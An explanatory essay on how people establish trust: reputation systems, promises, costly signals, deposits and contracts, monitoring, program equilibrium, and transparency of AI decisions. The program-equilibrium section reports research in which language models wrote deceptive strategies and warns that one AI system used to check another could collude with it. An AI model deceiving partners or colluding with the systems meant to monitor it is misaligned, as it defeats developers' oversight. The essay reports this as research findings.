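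People also judge strangers by their record in a different role. Charness and colleagues showed trustors in a trust game either how often their partner had repaid trust or how often he had trusted others. Both kinds of record increased trust by the same amount overall, although only the first shows directly what the partner does with other people's money.

### Merchants who traded on their names

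Medieval merchants had to trust agents in distant ports whom they could not watch. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif used the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, to study how they did this. An agent could sell a merchant's goods, report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. According to Greif, the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, shared news by letter and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. Members could also cheat a known cheat without being counted as cheats themselves, much as the standing rule allows a good person to refuse to help a bad one.

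In Greif's theory, a merchant has a selfish reason to join the boycott. An honest agent has many future commissions to lose, so a moderate wage keeps him from stealing. An agent whom everyone else avoids has little to lose and would need a higher wage. Even a merchant he has never cheated therefore does better to hire someone else. In image scoring, by contrast, a person who refuses to help a cheat is worse off for it.

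Greif's best-known example is Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem whom traders accused of embezzlement in about 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the man he had wronged. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that the traders used courts and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. Greif replied that Edwards and Ogilvie had relied on unrepresentative cases and that the law played only a marginal role in dealings between merchants and agents. Abun's case suggests that news of misconduct could travel far and lead merchants to stop dealing with an agent, but it cannot show whether merchants had a general agreement to punish cheats, or how much the threat of a lawsuit contributed.

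Letters work less well when there are too many traders for everyone to keep up with the gossip. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled a solution inspired by the merchant judges of medieval trade fairs. Before an exchange, a trader can pay a judge to look up whether the other party has any unpaid fines. If he does this and the other party then cheats him, he can complain, and the judge can award damages. The judge cannot force anyone to pay, but he keeps a record of those who don't, and nobody who checks the record will trade with them.

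The cap exchange shows how this could work with a new partner each time. Cheating gains a trader 1, so damages of at least 1 remove the temptation. If the chance of another exchange is three quarters, he can expect three more. Each is worth 1 more to him than keeping his own cap, or 0.9 after paying 0.1 to consult the judge. If he refused to pay damages, he would be shut out and lose 2.7, so he will pay any damages up to that amount. Traders have a reason to check the record, since they can't complain if they haven't, and a reason to complain if they are cheated, since they may receive damages.

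The model shows that a judge without police could sustain trade, but it doesn't show that medieval judges did so. Edwards and Ogilvie have argued that rulers and their officials enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs, the main historical example.

### Online ratings

Online marketplaces keep records of how millions of strangers have behaved in past trades. In a laboratory market that Charness and colleagues describe, buyers and sellers were more trusting and trustworthy with a feedback system than without one, but less so than when they dealt repeatedly with the same partner.

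Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser, John Swanson and Kate Lockwood measured what a good record is worth in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). A well-established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when buying from the established name. Since he was the seller in every case, the difference came from the record, not the quality of his service. In a second experiment, buyers paid new sellers with one or two negative ratings no less than those with none. Either buyers did not look closely, or they already expected so little of a newcomer that a complaint made no difference.

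Ratings become less informative when nearly everyone gets a good one. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, found that the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller had 100%. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), by Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, found that the share of jobs with a perfect rating on a website for hiring freelancers rose from about a third to about 85% in less than a decade. Clients were more critical when the site asked for their opinion privately, which suggests that some of them did not want to harm the freelancer in public. Once most people receive five stars, four stars looks like a serious complaint, so a kind client feels more pressure to give five.

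Fear of retaliation also kept criticism off eBay. Buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer a bad one with another. An unhappy buyer could protect his record by not leaving a rating. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

Fake reviews are easiest to post on sites that do not check whether the reviewer was a customer. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, where only people who had booked could. Hotels had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, when a nearby competitor had more to gain from faking them. Requiring proof of purchase does not prevent all fake reviews, however. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon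 sellers who recruited real buyers through Facebook groups and refunded them in return for five-star reviews. The products' ratings and sales rose, then fell after the recruiting stopped, as one-star reviews became more common.

A seller with a terrible record can also abandon it and open a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, people have to treat newcomers with suspicion, because otherwise a cheat could start again after every theft. Honest newcomers then have to earn trust by accepting worse treatment for a while. For example, buyers paid the postcard dealer less when the dealer sold under new names.

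### What a reputation system needs

A reputation can influence someone's behaviour only if they expect to keep the name attached to it. Milinski describes an experiment in which students contributed to a common fund under two pseudonyms. They used only one of the names in a helping game, where other players could see what they had contributed. The students contributed much more under the name they would use in the helping game.

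Reports must also be accurate enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating. In the helping model, let *h* be the probability that people hear something bad about a cheat, and *f* the probability that they hear something bad about an honest person. Cheating then costs (*h* − *f*)*b* on average, so the condition for honesty becomes *h* − *f* > *c*/*b*. When help costs 2 francs and is worth 4, the gap must be more than 50 percentage points. If 90% of cheats and 10% of honest people get bad reports, honesty is in a selfish person's interest. If malicious gossip raises the second figure to 50%, the gap falls to 40 points and honesty is no longer in that person's interest, even though cheats still get bad reports just as often. Inflated ratings also narrow the gap, by reducing the number of bad reports about cheats.

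Accurate reports have no effect unless somebody will act on them. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, groups kept contributing to a common fund as long as they alternated this with a helping game, in which players gave less to those who had not contributed. When the experimenters announced that the helping game was over, contributions collapsed. The players kept the same names and records, but nobody would have a chance to reward them.

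Finally, starting again under a new name must cost a seller more than he can gain by cheating. Suppose he needs 50 sales at $20 each to build a good record, and earns 8% less on each of those sales. Abandoning his old name would cost him about $80. That is enough to stop him from keeping a buyer's $20 without sending the postcards, but not from keeping $1,000 without sending a camera.

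## How can people show that they will keep their word?

A seller with no reputation can still promise to send the camera. If all sellers cared only about money, buyers would ignore the promise, because a thief would make it too. But in experiments, people behave much more honestly after making a promise, even when nobody can enforce it. A buyer who wants more than a promise can ask for something that a dishonest seller would not want to give.

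### Talk that binds nobody

Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments. A model of pure self-interest usually didn't fit the results, and its fit was worst for the effects of language. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren) reports that Sally's analysis covered 37 papers with 130 experimental conditions, and that face-to-face conversation had the strongest effect of any factor he examined. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that communication increased cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points, citing Sally and a later review.

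Meeting in person changes several things at once, since players also see whom they would be cheating. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) therefore used written messages between anonymous players in a trust game played only once. If the trustor stayed out, each player got $5. If she trusted, the trustee could keep $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 unless it came up 1. If she got nothing, she couldn't tell whether he had cheated or rolled a 1.

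| | Trustors who trusted | Trustees who chose to roll |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 56% | 44% |
| Trustee could write to trustor | 74% | 67% |
| Trustor could write to trustee | 67% | 39% |

Only messages from the trustee made a statistically significant difference. In a second version, each player got $7 if the trustor stayed out, so the trustor had to be at least 70% sure that the trustee would roll for trusting to pay off on average. In this version, 83% of trustees who promised to roll did so, compared with 16% of those who could have promised but did not.

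Part of that gap may exist because honest people are more willing to promise. But the overall share of trustees who rolled rose in both versions, and it would have stayed the same if messages had only sorted honest trustees from dishonest ones. The trustees were probably not trying to impress the experimenter, since *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure and got statistically indistinguishable results.

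Ben-Ner and colleagues let both players communicate before a trust game like the one Berg and colleagues introduced. Some pairs could only exchange proposed amounts, while others could also chat. Both kinds of communication helped, but chatting helped more, and trustees who gave explicit verbal assurances were more trustworthy on average.

### Guilt, or a wish to keep one's word?

Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they were expecting. Let τ be the trustee's estimate of how likely the trustor thought he was to roll, and γ his sensitivity to guilt. A roll is worth $10 to her on average, so if he keeps the money he disappoints her by 10τ dollars. He rolls when

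14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4.

If he thinks she put the chance that he would roll at 40%, he will roll only if disappointing her by a dollar bothers him more than losing a dollar himself (γ above 1). If his promise raises her estimate to 80%, γ only has to be above 0.5. In every version of the experiment, trustees who rolled gave higher estimates of what trustors had expected of them than those who did not roll did. But honest people may assume that others expect honesty from them, in which case the belief would not be what made them roll.

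Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the recipient's expectations. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, and most promised to roll if the computer picked them to decide. The computer then picked one decider from each pair and moved half of the deciders to a new recipient. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat, but recipients did not know whether they had a new partner. Recipients who had been promised a roll therefore expected about as much whether the promise came from their decider or from someone else.

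Students who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they were paired with the person they had promised. When they were paired with someone who had received another student's promise, they rolled 54% of the time, about as often as students who had promised nothing. Their estimates of what the recipient expected barely differed between the two cases. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, apart from any wish to avoid disappointing others.

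Guilt about disappointing others may still be part of why people keep promises. In a later trust game, the trustor's expectations affected whether trustees kept their promises, but only promises they had made directly to that trustor. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) also found, in *Broken Promises*, that a ready-made promise the sender could not reword worked hardly better than silence. If people simply disliked breaking any promise, the ready-made one should have worked too. Guilt and a dislike of breaking promises probably operate together, and they are hard to separate because a sincere promise usually raises expectations.

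Promises also help cooperative people find each other. In an Amsterdam experiment by He and colleagues, people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and 21% cooperated if they met their partner only afterwards. A silent ten-second meeting beforehand made little difference. Two minutes of conversation raised cooperation to 43% when the experimenters banned any statement that could turn out to be a lie about the speaker's choice, and to 77% when they allowed promises. The researchers attribute about a quarter of the total increase to people feeling bound by what they had said, and the rest to people judging whether their partner would cooperate, since many are willing to cooperate with someone who will do the same.

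### Signals that a cheat cannot afford

A promise costs a cheat nothing to make, so it is as easy to imitate as an honest smile. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy person would find too expensive to copy. Let *v* be what someone gains by winning another person's trust, and *c* what the signal costs him. The signal separates the two kinds of people if

*c* < *v* for the trustworthy, and *c* > *v* for the untrustworthy.

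In Kreps's trust game, an honest trustee gains $10 from being trusted and a dishonest one gains $15. A signal that costs both the same would have to cost less than $10, so that the honest trustee would send it, and more than $15, so that the dishonest one would not. That is impossible, so trustees can't show they are honest in that game simply by burning money. For a signal to work, trust must be worth more to honest people than to dishonest ones, or the signal must cost honest people less.

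Trust can be worth more to honest people than to cheats if honesty keeps their customers coming back. Suppose customers will deal five times with a shopkeeper who treats them well, but only once with one who cheats them. If he earns $10 from an honest deal and $15 from cheating, trust is worth $50 to an honest shopkeeper and $15 to one who cheats the first time. A shopkeeper who spends $30 on a sign with his name on it shows that he isn't planning to take the first $15 and disappear, because he would lose money. But a patient, selfish shopkeeper could also buy the sign, deal honestly four times and cheat on the fifth, earning $55 before the cost of the sign. The sign is therefore evidence that a shopkeeper plans to stay, but not that he will be honest in his last deal.

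*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) uses patience in a similar way. In its model, patient people are more likely both to contribute to a group project and to repay trust later, so others can judge how trustworthy someone is from their contributions. The signal depends on how much a person gives up to contribute, and it would work even if the project benefited nobody.

A signal can also cost less for someone who cares about the recipient. Suppose a trustee can first spend $18 on help that is worth $20 to the trustor. A selfish trustee would lose $18 to gain $15 by betraying her. A trustee who values each of her dollars at 50 cents gets $10 of satisfaction from helping, so the help costs him a net $8. If she then trusts him, he prefers to honour that trust, because $10 for each of them is worth $15 to him, while betraying her is worth $12.50. He will therefore pay for the signal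 and keep his word. *Cooperating to show that you care* analyses such cases, in which one person can help another before the other decides whether to trust him.

People seem to consider whether a generous act could be a tactic. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had people divide money in a dictator game before a trust game. Only some knew that their choice might affect whether others trusted them later. Generosity won the most trust when the giver had not known about the second game and others could see what he had given. It won less trust when it might have been strategic or when others had only the giver's word for it. Ungenerous people lied about what they had given when they could, and then betrayed those who believed them.

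### Emotions, and helping without asking the price

Robert Frank's theory of emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) is also about signals that cheats cannot copy. In Kreps's game, a trustee gets $10 if he honors trust and $15 if he betrays it. If he would give up more than $5 to avoid feeling guilty, he prefers to honor it. Such a trustee ends up $10 better off than a known cheat, whom nobody trusts, but only if trustors can tell that he would feel guilty. Frank thinks they sometimes can, from signs in his face and voice. If people could show these signs only by having the feeling, a cheat who showed them would no longer want to cheat.

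It is unclear whether these signs depend on the feeling. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* found that game-show contestants who started the laughter were more likely to cooperate. But anyone can laugh easily, and there is no good reason to think that laughing is genetically tied to cooperating. It may just show that someone wants to work together, and a person planning to cheat could fake that. Strangers can predict one another with modest success after a conversation, which suggests that such signs carry a little information.

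People can also show that they are reliable by how they make decisions. Suppose that helping a friend costs $1 nine times out of ten and $20 the tenth time, and that keeping the friendship is worth $10 on each occasion. A selfish friend who checks the price will help when it is $1 and refuse when it is $20. One who helps without checking pays an average of $2.90, which is less than the friendship is worth, and can be relied on when help is expensive. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use a model of this kind in *Cooperate without looking* to explain why we care what people think and not just what they do.

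*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, people could look up the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the experimenters measured how long people took to decide. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Those who cooperated without calculating were trusted more and also proved more trustworthy.

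Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs. One player had 10 pence and could help someone whose trust a third person had betrayed. The price of helping was somewhere between nothing and 10 pence, and the player could check it first. If the partner would learn whether they had checked, 69% checked, compared with 78% if the partner would not. The pair then played a trust game:

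| First player's decision | Share of money that partners sent them | Share of money they returned |
|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking | 63% | 49% |
| Checked, then helped | 61% | 44% |
| Checked, then refused | 30% | 21% |
| Refused without checking | 29% | 16% |

Helpers who had not checked the price were somewhat more trustworthy, but their partners hardly noticed. The difference between 63% and 61% was not statistically significant, although it was larger and significant among partners who had understood the instructions best. Whether someone had helped at all was far more informative than whether they had checked. People who paid to punish the betrayer were not significantly more trustworthy if they had done so without checking.

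### Deposits, hostages and contracts

A person can also give himself more to lose. If the trustee in Kreps's game hands over a deposit that he forfeits by betraying trust, betrayal pays him $15 minus the deposit, while honesty still pays $10. Any deposit above $5 makes honesty the better choice. If only half of all betrayals are discovered, the deposit has to be above $10.

A deposit like this is a commitment, a step people take to make a later betrayal impossible or to attach a penalty to it. It works on kind people, selfish people and people whose motives nobody understands, as long as they would mind losing the money. An AI system might not mind such a loss, which is one reason to ask whether its promise can bind it at all.

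The trustee now has to trust whoever holds the deposit, since a dishonest holder may keep it, as some landlords do. A hostage reduces this problem if it matters much more to the giver than to the holder. Rulers once guaranteed treaties by handing over a son. A wedding ring that would sell for $20 but means a great deal to its owner can secure a much larger loan, and the lender has little to gain by keeping it.

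Contracts rely on a court to impose the penalty, so they depend on someone being able to prove what happened. Kessler and Leider note that most contracts are remarkably simple and often omit useful terms. Possible reasons include the cost of drafting, outcomes that nobody can verify and events that nobody foresaw. People may also prefer to do without a contract. Ben-Ner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players could make their agreements binding with a contract, but the large majority of exchanges went ahead without one.

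### Trust and assurance

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, assurance means seeing that a partner's incentives will make him cooperate. Trust, in this narrower sense, is a tendency to think well of a partner when information about him is incomplete. Parents who count on a sitter because he would lose a large deposit if he broke his word have assurance, even if they think he is dishonest.

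Assurance can keep people with partners they would otherwise leave. A merchant who buys only from his cousin is safe from fraud, but if a stranger sells the same cloth for $20 less, the merchant pays $20 for that safety with each purchase. Yamagishi theorized that people with more general trust find it easier to leave such relationships when better offers appear. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe ran experiments in the United States and Japan that supported part of this theory, reported in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*. People tended to stay with particular partners when they risked being cheated, but those with more general trust did so less.

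Yamagishi used the distinction to explain why Japan could have stable, cooperative business relationships without much trust in strangers. The World Economic Forum's *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018) describes later research that fits this view. Japanese participants were more willing than British participants to make costly commitments to a relationship when doing so reduced their financial risk.

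### What does a kept contract show about character?

If a deposit is large enough to make everyone behave well, good behaviour does not show who would be honest without it. Suppose 50 of 100 trustees are honest and 50 are selfish. With a $6 deposit, all 100 honour trust, so the chance that a trustee who does so is honest is still 50%. Willingness to pay the deposit does not show who is honest either, because a selfish trustee also gains by paying it, behaving well and getting it back. With a $3 deposit, a selfish trustee makes $12 by betraying trust and $10 by honouring it, so in a single round only honest trustees honour it. The trustor learns more from the smaller deposit, but it covers only part of the $5 she loses if the trustee betrays her.

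*Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan on what happens when a contract ends. A trustor could keep $8 or pass it to a trustee, which turned it into $24. The trustee could then split the money equally or keep $20 and leave the trustor $4. In the first two of four rounds, some trustors heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of them passed the money on. When they then heard that their partner had rejected the contract, only about 40% passed it on. Among trustors who never had contracts, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and that share did not fall in the third round.

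Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that trustors had credited their partner's good behaviour to the contract rather than to him. That can explain why the two rounds did not build trust, but it does not fully explain the fall. If trustors had learned nothing about their partner, they should have trusted him about as often as the other group trusted a new partner, which was 86% of the time. They trusted him less than that, probably partly because he had just turned down a contract he had accepted before, which looks like a sign that he was planning to cheat. The experiment would be stronger evidence about contracts themselves if an outsider had cancelled them.

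Other research suggests that the effect extends beyond this design. Kuwabara cites a growing number of studies in which strong enforcement made cooperation look like a response to penalties, and people became less trusting once the enforcement ended. Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, studied how contract terms affected trust between businesses after a dispute. Terms meant to control the other side raised trust in its competence but lowered trust in its goodwill, and made the businesses less likely to keep working together. Terms that helped them coordinate made them more likely to continue.

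Contracts and trust can also grow together. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports research by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that challenges the idea that formal contracts displace trust. A contract may make people willing to start a relationship they would otherwise have avoided, and they can then learn about each other from how they behave in situations it does not cover. If a babysitter's contract requires him to stay until midnight, the parents learn little about his character when he does. They learn more if their train is late and he waits until one without asking for extra pay, although he may also be hoping for another booking.

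## Does seeing how a decision-maker works make trust better founded?

Seeing how someone reaches decisions makes trust better founded if the observer can understand what they see and the decision-maker does not alter it to influence the observer. Parents can't see perfectly into a babysitter's mind, but game theorists have used computer programs in place of people to work out how much a perfect view would help.

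### Programs that read each other

In the one-shot cap exchange, a selfish Bill gains nothing by reading Rose's mind, because he does better keeping his cap whatever she has decided. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Bill might submit a program that gives the cap if the other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps the cap.

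If Rose submits the same program, both give their caps and get 2 each. If she submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap, and she gets 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He proved that the same method can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as he would if the others tried to minimize his payoff. The folk theorem gives a similar result for patient players in a repeated game, but the programs need only one round.

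The method is fragile because it depends on exact copying. If Rose writes the same rule in slightly different code, both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this kind of program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), because it cooperates only with its own clique. A population of such programs would be in an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

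People cannot use the method. Rose can tell Bill how she makes decisions, but she can't give him a copy of her mind to compare with his own. Even if she could, she might change her mind after he had looked. A program can't change after being read, because the computer that lets the programs read each other also runs them. The players rely on that computer to run the code it displayed, so their cooperation depends on commitment as well as transparency.

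Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program, FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. The two programs no longer need to look alike, and FairBot can't be cheated as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

When two FairBots meet, their reasoning seems circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate anyway. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here S is "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of S would make both programs cooperate, because it would include the proof that each one needs about the other. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs find that proof and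 cooperate.

Proving things about ordinary software is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which contestants could submit any program and every program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. Analysing it had worked so badly for other contestants that it was better not to try. Developers of language models have a similar problem, even though they can inspect every parameter.

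Glass's own game uses strategies written in plain language instead of code. After reading the other player's strategy, a player can split a sum equally with them or take all of it. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and applied them. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took the money came last. Conditional cooperation required little sacrifice, because with a sum of 60, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

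In this game, the published text is the player's real strategy because the AI model applies that text as written, whereas a company can publish one policy and follow another. Programs that can read each other's code can still deceive. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote such programs, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

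Most agents know only a little about one another, for example that they come from the same company. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information made more cooperation stable and also led to more cooperation when the highest-earning programs were allowed to spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because if a developer uses one AI system to check another, cooperation between the two is collusion, and the developer may want them to know less about each other.

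### What monitoring does to people

People can learn something about one another by watching or checking, but the person being watched may react to it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a related reaction, how people respond to being controlled. A worker had 120 points and could give some to a boss, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the boss decided whether to require a minimum. When the minimum was 10, workers gave an average of 17.5 points if the boss imposed it and 23 if the boss did not. The boss therefore earned an average of 35 points by controlling the worker and 46 by trusting him.

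A minimum makes selfish workers give more than they would have, but it discourages generous workers, who may take it as a sign of distrust. Which effect is larger seems to vary. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 students. They largely confirmed that control discourages people, but usually too little to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. In Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, people again responded well to a boss who chose not to control them, though less so online than in the laboratory. Bosses still earned most by choosing the highest level of control.

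People may also exaggerate their resentment of control when no money is at stake. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues paid another 228 participants a flat fee, so that their choices did not affect anyone's earnings, the hidden costs of control did outweigh its benefits. Surveys that ask employees how they would react to monitoring could therefore overstate the harm. The reason for the control also matters. People object less to a minimum that binds both sides or protects something the boss already owns.

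These experiments limited what workers could do, but did not test the effect of watching how they work, which is closer to transparency. Ethan Bernstein studied that in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), at a very large mobile phone factory in China. The production floor was open so that managers could see every line. Students who took jobs there on his behalf found that workers had invented faster ways of assembling phones, but went back to the official method whenever a manager approached. The workers expected explaining a departure from the rules to be more trouble than hiding it.

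Bernstein then put curtains around some of the production lines, chosen at random. Output on those lines rose by 10–15%. Employees on the open floor had been working differently because managers could see them, so a better view taught managers less about how they really worked. The study covered only a few lines in one factory, and the size of the gain may not carry over to other workplaces. Managers could also still check the results by counting the phones.

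### Reasons that outsiders can accept

Demands for openness can also distort the reasons people give. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002) that deception, rather than secrecy, damages trust, and that transparency removes secrecy but doesn't necessarily reduce deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less honestly. Publishing more information also doesn't help readers who can't judge it. O'Neill would rather give people the means to check particular claims, so that they can trust only what is reliable.

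C. Thi Nguyen makes a related argument in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they can invent reasons that sound better to outsiders, which is a kind of lying. Or they can do only what outsiders will understand, which makes them worse at their jobs. One of Nguyen's examples is rating charities by how little they spend on administration. Donors easily understand that figure, but a charity can improve it by cutting the staff who check whether its programmes work.

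Nguyen does not conclude that experts should escape scrutiny, because oversight also catches those who are corrupt or biased. How much oversight distorts experts' behaviour depends partly on what the observer does with the information. If parents watch a babysitter to understand him, he has little reason to pretend. If they deduct money for every mistake he admits, they will probably hear about fewer mistakes.

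### Is it a double standard to ask more of AI?

Some philosophers think that people demand more openness from machines than they have ever had from each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the best-known case for this view. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
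2. If they are, then it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

The first premise rests on evidence that people often don't know what caused their decisions, as when participants defended photographs they had not chosen. The second rests on society letting judges and doctors decide anyway. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation should give the kind of reason people normally give one another. Someone refused a loan wants to know that her income was too low, and has little use for a list of the parameters involved.

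Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. In his view, people can tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes are "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". These processes evolved slowly and in similar conditions, and everyone has long experience of the results. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. A person and an AI system could therefore be equally opaque, but the AI system would be much more likely to do something nobody had thought of. For example, Hill says that people are racist in fairly predictable ways, whereas an AI system might discover new ways to be racist and to hide it.

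Hill exaggerates how uniform people are. In trust games, some trustees keep nearly everything and others are generous, though both behaviours are familiar and a trustor can imagine either. Hill also understates how uniform an AI model is in one respect, since every copy of it has the same parameters. But what people have learned about one model may not apply to the version that replaces it a few months later.

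Hill's argument also implies that transparency is one of several ways to make up for missing experience. He grants that if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had observed it for a long time and found it as predictable as a human, there might be no relevant difference between the two. A bank could then have good grounds to use an opaque system if it had tested the system enough on the decisions the system would make.

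There are two further reasons to hold machines to a different standard. First, ordinary reasons don't explain a technical fault. If an automated car brakes on an empty road because of a bad sensor, "it thought it saw a pedestrian" might satisfy a passenger, but an engineer has to find the bad sensor. Second, a person's stated reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires an equally inexperienced applicant the next day, so she has a motive to be consistent. In an experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people who had been tricked into defending the opposite of their stated political opinion often still held the new opinion a week later. A stated reason can therefore help predict a person's later decisions even if it misdescribes the earlier one. When separate software explains a program's decisions,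 its explanations don't influence what the program does later.

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) argues that transparency is necessary for trust. This is hard to reconcile with how people trust each other, because trust is most useful where they can't check on each other. The claim is more plausible for AI systems that people have no other evidence about. But von Eschenbach also says that the tools for making opaque systems transparent currently do little for most observers. He thinks making the whole system of people and institutions around AI more trustworthy would be more productive. Patients already depend on such a system when they choose a doctor, since few could judge her reasoning but most can find out whether she has a licence.

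### Do people understand human decision-makers?

People overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked roughly 1,200 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a human or an algorithm made a certain decision. Half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
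|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People thought they understood the judge much better than the algorithm, but the difference nearly disappeared once they had tried to explain.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to projection, the habit of using one's own mind as a guide to someone else's. In a second experiment, they told some people that it is easy to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and told others that it is very hard. The first group overestimated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, and the second by 0.48. The information did not significantly change how much people overestimated their understanding of the algorithm. In a third experiment, the illusion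 of understanding a radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36 when people first wrote about how they differed from one. In a further experiment, the illusion made people trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones.

Someone who cannot explain how a radiologist reads a scan may still be able to predict how she will behave. Most people can guess that she will be less careful when she is exhausted and that she would be horrified to have missed a tumour. They can make these guesses by projection, which can also give fairly accurate estimates of how much money strangers will return. The experiments show that people overrate their understanding of how others think, which weakens one reason for preferring human decision-makers, but people may still know more about other people than they do about algorithms.

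### Do explanations help people rely on AI?

An explanation helps if it leads people to accept more of an AI system's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. In recent experiments, explanations have often led people to accept more of both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model. Adding explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

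How much harm this does depends on how often the system is right. Suppose explanations make people 15 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. If the system is right about 80 questions in 100, people will accept 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. If it is right about 40, they will accept 6 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. In both cases people trust the system more, but their trust is no better founded because they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

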